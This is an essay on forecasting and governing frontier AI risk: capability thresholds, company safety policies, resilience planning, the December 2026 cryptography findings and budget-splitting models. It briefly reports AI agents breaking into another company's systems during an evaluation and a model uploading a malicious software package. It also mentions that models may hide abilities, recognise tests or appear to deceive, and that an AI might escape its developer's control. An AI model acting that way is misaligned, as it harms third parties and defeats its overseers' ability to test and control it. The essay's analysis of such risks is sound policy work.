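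The next step is to define the capability that would enable the harm, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He describes it as the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of success. That might mean more than a 10% chance for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The forecast depends on people as well as AI, because if novices would fail even with an expert on call, good advice isn't the capability to worry about. Researchers can check this before the AI exists by having a human expert answer novices' questions, and Karnofsky mentions that some were already trying to do so.

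A figure like 10% needs a justification. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends first deciding what likelihood of a given harm is acceptable. The company then maps how a model could lead to that harm and looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

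Here is how the calculation might go, with invented numbers. Suppose N people a year attempt an attack, each would succeed with probability p if the model helped, and the protections stop a share s of them from getting that help. Ignoring attacks that would succeed anyway, the expected number of successes a year is

N × p × (1 − s).

Without protections, five attempts a year that each have a 10% chance of success give a 41% chance of at least one success a year. If the government accepts only a 0.1% chance, the protections must stop 99.8% of attempts from getting help. If there are actually 50 attempts a year, the protections must stop 99.98%.

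Nobody has good data on the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the thresholds, which are easier to check. They also think companies have paid too little attention to how likely harm is. A capability that could cause enormous harm may still be unlikely to cause it, for example if attackers can't get access to the model. A threshold that ignores this can be too strict.

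The company then needs a test. The ideal test would compare novices trying to make and release the weapon with and without the model's help, but nobody could run it. Researchers could substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive, so most tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well is not necessarily a good adviser.

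Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeds, the company should assume a strong possibility that the model could also help an amateur make the weapon, because there is no practical way left to show otherwise.

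Models also improve between tests, so companies leave a margin and act when a model gets near the threshold. Choosing the margin requires a level forecast. Anthropic's first policy used a sixfold margin in scale. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of updates that it hadn't designed one area's tests to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't confidently predict a margin. The company dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Scaling laws are little help in choosing a margin because they predict a model's average loss, not what it will be able to do.

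In Karnofsky's example, users must be reliably unable to get the dangerous advice, and outsiders must be very unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. Planning these protections requires forecasting dates, since they must be ready before the capability is, and forecasting whether they will work. In 2024 it was still possible to jailbreak the leading models, and Karnofsky warned that nobody could guarantee a solution within any particular time.

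Finally, someone has to check the company's work and decide what happens if a model fails. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that the developer pause some of its research, that other developers be told of the result and pause related work too, and that they all resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. In the voluntary version, only public pressure enforces this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and finds that eight include conditions for halting development.

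Predicting whether a company would really halt means predicting how it would behave when a rival is about to overtake it. Karnofsky doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from racing towards large profits, and expects the approach to need outside auditors and regulation in the long run. Until then, he suggests an escape clause that releases a company from its commitments if a competitor that has made no such commitments is close to building a more capable model.

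### The lists and the events of 2026

Karnofsky chose candidate tripwires by five criteria. Each needed a plausible route to harm, a protection that would be hard to put in place, very high potential damage, a description clear enough to design a limit eval from, and a chance of emerging fairly soon. The damage criterion required a real possibility of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He also kept mostly to abilities that some people already have, which makes the list short and testable but leaves out most abilities that no human has had.

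The leading companies' lists overlap with his and with each other. The newest are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

| Area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
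|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned AI (acting against its developers' intentions) | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| Persuasion or manipulation | No | Removed in 2025 | Yes |

Of these areas, cyber capability and automated AI research caused the most formal concern in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Karnofsky had listed both in 2024, so his choice of subjects held up well. Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold can't be a failure of foresight, because everyone else had one.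 Its four thresholds also don't cover the weaknesses in internet cryptography that it and OpenAI announced in December.

The lists were less accurate about how harm would happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most cyber and weapons thresholds are designed for a malicious person using a released or stolen model, so the protections they require do little while a developer is testing its own system. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

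Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI, but it covers only sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that one of the company's models uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software. Such an incident can be serious and still fall far short of the threshold. A high threshold is reasonable for a rule that might stop a company's work, but smaller incidents then need some other rule.

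### When a test can't rule the capability out

Even if the right capability is on the list, a test can miss it. A different prompt, more training or better tools may bring out an ability that the testers never saw. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it make several attempts. Tests can also overstate a model's ability when it has memorised similar problems.

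To interpret a test that finds no dangerous capability, a company needs a forecast of how likely the model was to have it and some idea of how often the test misses it. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the capability, and its test never raises a false alarm but misses the capability one time in ten. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If the test instead missed the capability half the time, the chance would fall only to about 11%.

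In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that they recognise tests more often than it thinks.

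One way to handle this doubt, as in OpenAI's August announcement, is to respond when a company can't rule a capability out instead of waiting for proof. This makes a missed danger less likely, but will produce more alarms as models get better at the easy tests. A company will then add protections it doesn't need if it treats every alarm as real, or lose the benefit of the rule if it starts discounting them.

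### A threshold met by forecast

A company can also recognise a capability correctly but too late. At the doubling time reported in November 2026, METR's time horizon grows about threefold in six months, which was Anthropic's interval between full assessments in 2024. A model could go from well below a threshold to well above it between two tests. Google DeepMind has tried to get earlier warning. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April update added "tracked capability levels", at which the company starts assessing and reducing a risk before a model reaches the critical level.

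Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard it can be to predict timing. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold.

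*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what happened as Anthropic neared that threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 gives an improvement of about 76 times, compared with 81 at a factor of 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Better data over the next few months didn't settle the question, because METR's estimate for October had an interval from 1.3 to 3.

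In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. A rule that counts expectations makes sense here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is over. In the same filing, Anthropic conceded that much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

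Outsiders can't check the forecast's accuracy. Anthropic doesn't state in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its redactions kept METR from sharing forecasts for future models. If Anthropic gave a probability and a date, others could check later whether its judgement was sound. Such checks would matter even more if a company used an optimistic forecast to decide that it had *not* met a threshold.

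Meeting the threshold also doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its own plans include keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, and outside review of its risk reports. The policy recommends far more for the whole industry, such as strong evidence that even a company's chief executive couldn't misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

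Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Companies keep their best models secret, so Anthropic may rarely have enough evidence for either, as it acknowledges in the policy.

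### Moving the line

Anthropic's earlier promises were firmer. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release or store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required protections were in place. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this rule with separate plans for the company and recommendations for the industry, two weeks after Anthropic had admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out the AI research threshold.

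Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is fair, but it also means the original commitment failed at its main purpose, which was to bind the company when stopping became expensive.

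Anthropic introduced its AI research threshold in October 2024 and also changed its definition four times, in March 2025 and in February, April and July 2026. The July change narrowed the threshold so that it would no longer count as crossed if progress stayed at the same speed, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met just four months later, which is evidence against the reasonable suspicion that it made the change to avoid its own rule.

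Some changes to thresholds do reflect better knowledge. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level first described, didn't call for stronger protections, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. A forecaster can also rewrite a badly worded question, but still has to answer the original. Companies could likewise report, each time they change a threshold, whether their current models have crossed the old one.

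A more radical proposal is for companies to make if-then commitments retroactively, acting as if they had written them several years ago, before they were used to what models can do. Someone writing in 2020 might have promised to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretend to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close, so on this view companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on which protections are needed and the companies have put them in place. They should do so even if it's unclear whether a model really crossed the line, because a pause is meant to respond to systems that *look* dangerous.

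Imagining a safety commitment from 2020 deals directly with the way people get used to each new capability, but it relies on hindsight. Nobody wrote the commitment in 2020, so whoever writes it now can choose conditions that models have since met and leave out the ones they haven't. People in 2020 also knew less about which abilities would be dangerous. A fairer version would use only documents that companies published at the time, such as the policies of 2023.

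### Why promise in advance?

The best argument for if-then commitments is that they require fewer forecasts than the alternatives. People who disagree about whether a capability is two years away or fifty can still agree on what to do if it appears. Both sides can accept such a commitment because it requires protection once the capability appears and little more than testing until then.

Suppose a protection costs $50 million, testing costs $1 million a year, and there is a 10% chance that the capability will appear within three years. Building the protection now costs $50 million. Testing for three years and building only if necessary costs $3 million plus an expected $5 million. But the saving depends on having enough warning. If the protection takes two years to build and the tests give only six months' notice, the company has to start building before it knows whether the capability will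 appear, and it again needs a forecast of the date to decide when to start.

Writing the rule early also makes it harder to find excuses later. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have seen the estimate. Setting a limit in advance doesn't remove the incentive, as Anthropic's revisions show, but the company then has to change a public document to loosen the limit, and outsiders can see the change and ask why.

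Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of, but argues that "perfect foresight is not needed" because many different dangers call for the same protections. Good security for model weights, for example, would help against thieves who wanted a model for a purpose that no list mentions. The argument works for broad protections like this one, but is much weaker for narrow ones, such as a filter that blocks questions about one type of weapon.

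### Slowing down without naming a capability

In late 2026 company leaders also proposed limits that don't depend on a list of capabilities. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident or concern prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety work. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

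The delay doesn't depend on forecasting which capability will be dangerous, but its effect may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Other companies keep working during the delay, and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. The extra safety work may be worth more than the lost time.

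Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait gives people time to find problems they hadn't thought to test for. If a fault appears on average once every 30 days of use, and is equally likely on any day, the chance of seeing it is 37% within 14 days, 86% within 60 and 95% within 90. Fourteen days is therefore enough to catch frequent faults but not most rare ones. A wait also won't reveal faults that appear only after the model starts work on its successor.

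Amodei still supports capability thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for a law covering risk assessments, testing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Ortutay quotes his proposal to block models that reach "certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

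The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which is one divided by the probability that a model typically gives to the next token in a text. A model that typically gives it 14% has a perplexity of about 7, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so each limit would be a minimum perplexity.

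A limit on perplexity has a big advantage over a limit on a named capability, because developers can predict perplexity accurately before training a large model. A company could know in advance that a planned model would cross the limit, without anyone having to think of the dangerous ability first. But perplexity barely changes when a model learns one specific ability, even a dangerous one.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection may be the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.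 The limit would therefore encourage progress that perplexity couldn't measure. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he also published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power easy to measure and forecast but only a very rough guide to risk, so they would use it to choose which models to examine more closely and use other measures to decide whether to stop. Perplexity could also be used to choose which models to examine. Crossing a perplexity limit would trigger more testing, including a search for capabilities no one has listed.

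## General resilience and how to divide effort

More testing will reveal some of the capabilities that nobody listed, but others will do harm before anyone has written a rule about them. Governments and companies can prepare by getting better at absorbing and repairing harm, whatever causes it. The same budget has to fund both this work and protection against named dangers, so planners need a way to divide it.

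### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described the choice between anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, and to recover and learn from them. A city that anticipates floods builds a wall along the river, while a resilient city trains rescue crews and keeps money in reserve. The wall does far more good in a flood, but it is useless in an earthquake, when the crews and money would still help.

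Wildavsky thought governments relied too much on anticipation. A society that guards against every danger it can imagine will spend heavily on dangers that never arrive, leaving less for those that do. He also objected to requiring proof that a new technology is safe before allowing it, because people often learn about a technology's dangers, and how to reduce them, by using it on a small scale.

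He still thought anticipation worked well when people could predict a danger and knew how to prevent it, as with a vaccine for a familiar disease. In AI, people can often do only one of these. Karnofsky could describe a model that advises would-be bioweapon makers, but in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse them.

The argument for learning from mistakes depends on people surviving them, so it is convincing for faulty kitchen appliances but much less convincing for an engineered pandemic.

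### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners in 1900 could have laid out streets differently for cars, but they had little idea what cars would do to cities.

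Better forecasts would ease the dilemma by revealing the harm earlier. Collingridge didn't expect forecasters to manage this, so he recommended keeping technologies easy to change after they have spread. This means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily.

Suppose a hospital can buy a computer system for $10 million that would cost $40 million to replace, or one for $12 million that would cost $5 million to replace. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The second is the better buy if the chance of needing a replacement is above about 6%. The hospital can choose between them with a rough estimate of that chance, even if it doesn't know what would go wrong.

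Some decisions about AI are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer can't recall the model after someone finds a dangerous use for it.

### Adapting society to AI

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, apply resilience to AI by dividing the path to harm into steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, and someone uses it harmfully. That use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Many safety measures act on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse requests or by limiting who can use it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and acts on the later steps.

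One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a scam email written for a particular person. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, for instance by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes the emails less likely to work, through better filters and staff training. Remedy limits the damage after someone falls for an email, for instance through insurance.

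Several mediocre measures can together remove most of the expected harm. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut it by 40%, independently of the others, about 22% remains (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on the models themselves to become less effective as training gets cheaper and more people can do it. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Controls can also block good uses, since a filter that stops a terrorist from asking about viruses may also stop a medical student.

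Societies have adapted to dangerous technologies before. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But by then cars had been in use for more than half a century, and a great many people had died on the roads.

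In this framework, resilience is a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. This cycle begins with a threat model, which describes how a particular AI system could lead to harm, so somebody still has to think of the danger.

Measures near the end of the chain depend less on knowing the cause. A hospital's backup generator will run whether an AI-assisted attack or a storm has cut off the power. But these measures act only after some harm has happened, and the generator doesn't help the homes and factories that have also lost power.

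The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies not failing. They also point out that a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a criminal. An email provider that can see who is sending what to whom can judge this better.

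Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would leave time to adapt. They may well be right about offices and hospitals, but a discovery can do harm without wide adoption. One criminal group with a new method of breaking encryption could threaten everyone who relies on it, even if most businesses had never used AI.

### Why resilience gets too little money

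Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even very good prevention fails eventually. A company with a 99% chance of stopping each of 100 independent attacks still has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

Mengesha's explanation is that resilience is a public good: it benefits many people, but only a few pay for it. Suppose an emergency team would cost one company $10 million and prevent $50 million of harm, spread evenly over 100 organisations. The team is worth having, but the company would avoid only $500,000 in losses, so it has no financial reason to pay.

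Cooperation is even harder when people don't know where the danger begins. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players contribute to a common fund to prevent a disaster. Contributions collapse when the players don't know how much they need to raise, even though they all want to succeed.

Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses. An authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that escapes its developer's control but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of power and water systems would each state in the register what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then spot gaps, such as two companies counting on the same outside experts. Firms might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

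The register would extend if-then commitments to what happens after prevention has failed, but it would still depend on a list of scenarios. Much of the preparation should also help in unlisted emergencies, since people who have rehearsed one crisis together know whom to call in another. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment against existential risks, and claims only that an additional dollar may now do more good elsewhere.

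### The cryptography findings of December 2026

An unexpected discovery tested these ideas at the end of 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had made the findings separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed.

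The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), nobody has disclosed whether the findings break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that anything using the common RSA or elliptic-curve methods was affected (quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai, 2026).

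Computers use methods like RSA to establish a secret key without any earlier contact and to verify each other's identity. RSA is safe only if factoring large numbers is hard, and elliptic-curve methods rely on the difficulty of a different problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, but nobody has built one that large.

In 2016 the US standards agency NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements that a quantum computer couldn't break, and published the first finished standards in 2024. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes such algorithms as protection against the new abilities of quantum computers. The two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

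These standards turned out to protect against the AI discoveries too, because their mathematics doesn't share the weaknesses. So when the government announced the problem, it could tell people the same day what to switch to. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed its advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards.

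### Foresight, luck or flexibility?

NIST was preparing for a single named threat, so this was not a success for general resilience. The content forecast was unusually precise because Shor had already published the algorithm and only a machine that could run it was missing. That forecast gave cryptographers an early start, which is why the preparation was useful in 2026. If they had begun only after the AI findings and taken the same eight years, the replacements would have been ready in about 2034.

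Still, having a second kind of mathematics ready protects against any discovery that affects only the first. Suppose each kind has a 20% chance of failing within a decade because a serious weakness is discovered. If the weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 4%, a fifth of the risk of relying on one. But they may be related, since the same AI system might attack both. If the second kind were 50% likely to fail when the first did, the chance that both fail would be 10%.

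AI has found weaknesses on both sides. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that cryptographers had designed to resist quantum computers. Shortly before the NSA's announcement, the company also published quantum algorithms that attack a class of lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

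The lattice algorithms don't break the standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that they beat existing attacks only when a number called the degree is extremely large, and the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also made no practical difference at ordinary sizes. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in its standards, though Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind them over the long run. Somebody may also improve the attack.

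People were somewhat lucky in which kind of cryptography AI weakened first. If it had seriously damaged lattices and left the older methods alone, the move to post-quantum standards would have replaced safer mathematics with weaker mathematics. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that the backup to lattices for exchanging keys is still unfinished. In case either kind fails, many web browsers combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

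The most general part of the preparation was crypto-agility, which means knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and being able to replace an algorithm without stopping work. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA treated replaceability as no less important than strength. The agency told operators to list the algorithms they use and to deal separately with equipment that can't be updated. This advice is close to what Collingridge recommended and would help just as much if lattice-based algorithms were the next to fail.

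A single case can't show how often preparation for one danger helps with another. People are discussing post-quantum cryptography because it did help, and they have no similar reason to remember precautions that didn't. To get a fair estimate, someone could take a list of precautions from, say, 2016 and count how many proved useful against something their designers hadn't considered.

### Where resilience fails

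Resilience works by recovery, so it can't help with permanent harm. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the cryptography case has a smaller one. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Changing the encryption in 2027 protects new messages but not those an adversary copied in 2026.

Data that must stay secret for a long time therefore needs early action. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is to add the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years it will take to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption, some secrets will get out. An organisation that must keep data secret for ten years and needs four years to change its systems is already too late to protect all of it if an attack is 12 years away.

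If AI progresses quickly, there may also be too little time to build resilience. An executive order in 2026 moved the US government's deadline for finishing the change to post-quantum standards from 2035 to 2030, which is still more than three years away. At the rate reported in November 2026, METR's time horizon would grow about a thousandfold in three years, though the rate may not last that long. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, but few organisations have as many engineers.

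In August 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and water plants. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories thought organisations had only months to prepare. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful claim of a "defenders' window", in which AI can help fix weaknesses that have built up over years. Some signatories sell AI and benefit if people respond by buying more of it, though the warning may still be right.

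Hurrying is also risky. Ryan advised organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys was a greater risk than the new algorithms.

Even general measures protect against only some kinds of threat. Crypto-agility helps if encryption is broken but doesn't counter propaganda, and backups help against sabotage but not theft. A planner who funds resilience is still predicting which kinds of things will break, though that prediction is much broader than a forecast of one capability.

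Part of the disagreement comes from treating two choices as one. Wildavsky pairs prevention with known dangers and recovery with unknown ones, but a measure can also prevent harm that nobody has described.

| | Aimed at one listed threat | Useful against many threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | A filter for questions about one weapon | Strong security for model weights |
| Limits or repairs harm | A stockpile of one vaccine | Backups and emergency funds |

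Only broad prevention can help against permanent harm from an unlisted threat. A general slowdown or a waiting period before using a new model belongs in the same category as security for model weights.

### Dividing a budget

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a targeted measure removes 80% of the harm if the threat that arrives was on the list, and none if it wasn't. A general measure that costs the same removes 30% in every case. If q is the chance that the threat was listed, the targeted measure removes 0.8q of the harm on average, and it is better when

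0.8q > 0.3, or q > 37.5%.

When q is 60%, the targeted measure removes 48% of the harm on average, and when q is 20%, it removes 16%. The model includes both of Wildavsky's conditions: q measures how well people can predict the danger, and the 80% measures how well they know how to prevent it. If the targeted measure removed only 40% of the harm from a listed threat, q would have to be above 75%.

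The agency that used the Good–Turing estimate put the chance of a new kind of incident at 15%. That estimate only counts incidents, but q should be the share of harm that listed threats cause. It is 85% only if new kinds of incident do as much harm on average as listed ones. If they do ten times as much, q falls to 0.85/(0.85 + 1.5), or about 36%, and the general measure becomes slightly better.

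So far the model favours spending everything on one measure or the other. Real budgets have diminishing returns, because people do the most useful things first. Suppose each measure's effect grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so that a quarter of the budget buys half of the full effect. If a share x goes to the targeted measure and the rest to the general one, the proportion of harm left is

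(1 − 0.8q√x) × (1 − 0.3√(1 − x)).

The first bracket is what the targeted measure leaves on average, and the second is the part of that which the general measure leaves.

| Share of harm from listed threats (q) | Removed if all targeted | Removed if all general | Best share for the targeted measure | Removed by the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 30% | 14% | 32% |
| 37.5% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
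| 50% | 40% | 30% | 75% | 44% |
| 80% | 64% | 30% | 97% | 65% |

Splitting is now always best, but it makes a large difference only when the two measures are about equally good. At 80%, the planner gains one percentage point by splitting and could reasonably choose not to.

Lead time can change the answer much more. In the choice between the two whole measures, if there is a 20% chance each year that the threat arrives, a measure that takes two years to build has a 64% chance (0.8²) of being ready in time, and one that takes eight years has a 17% chance (0.8⁸). If the targeted measure is the quick one, it is better whenever q is above about 10%. With a 5% chance each year, q would have to be above about 28%. Faster progress therefore favours whatever people can finish soonest, which isn't always the targeted measure. If the general measure is already in place and the targeted one takes two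 years, q has to be above 59% for the targeted one to be better, assuming the 20% annual chance.

General measures that work by recovery are also less useful when harm is permanent. Suppose half of the expected harm is permanent, the general measure can't reduce that half, and listed and unlisted threats are equally likely to cause it. The general measure then removes only 15% of all harm, and the targeted one is better when q is above about 19%. Neither measure reduces permanent harm from unlisted threats. A planner who thinks such harm is a large part of the total should fund broad prevention, such as security for model weights, before spending more on either measure.

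### Deciding without a trusted probability

All of these answers depend on q, which people may have no good way to estimate. One official could argue for 20% and another for 80%, and they might never settle the disagreement.

At the RAND Corporation, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed a method for such situations, now known as robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for a plan that does reasonably well in a very wide range of futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them. Analysts usually decide what is most likely to happen and choose the best plan for that.

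The analysts begin with a few candidate plans and a list of things they don't know, such as how fast a technology will improve. They then use a computer to work out how each plan would do in hundreds or thousands of combinations of these unknowns. For each combination, they can calculate a plan's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. They look for the conditions in which the leading plan does badly, change the plan to deal with them, and run the test again.

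The budget model provides a very small example with three futures, in which listed threats cause 20%, 50% or 80% of the harm. The table shows each plan's regret in percentage points of harm removed.

| Share of harm from listed threats | All targeted | All general | Equal split | 70% targeted, 30% general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 50% | 4 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 35 | 8 | 4 |
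| Largest regret | 16 | 35 | 8 | 5 |

The 70–30 plan never falls more than five points short, so the two officials could both accept it without agreeing on a probability. Mengesha recommends this approach for AI policy because it shifts the debate from what will happen to which actions would work acceptably in many futures.

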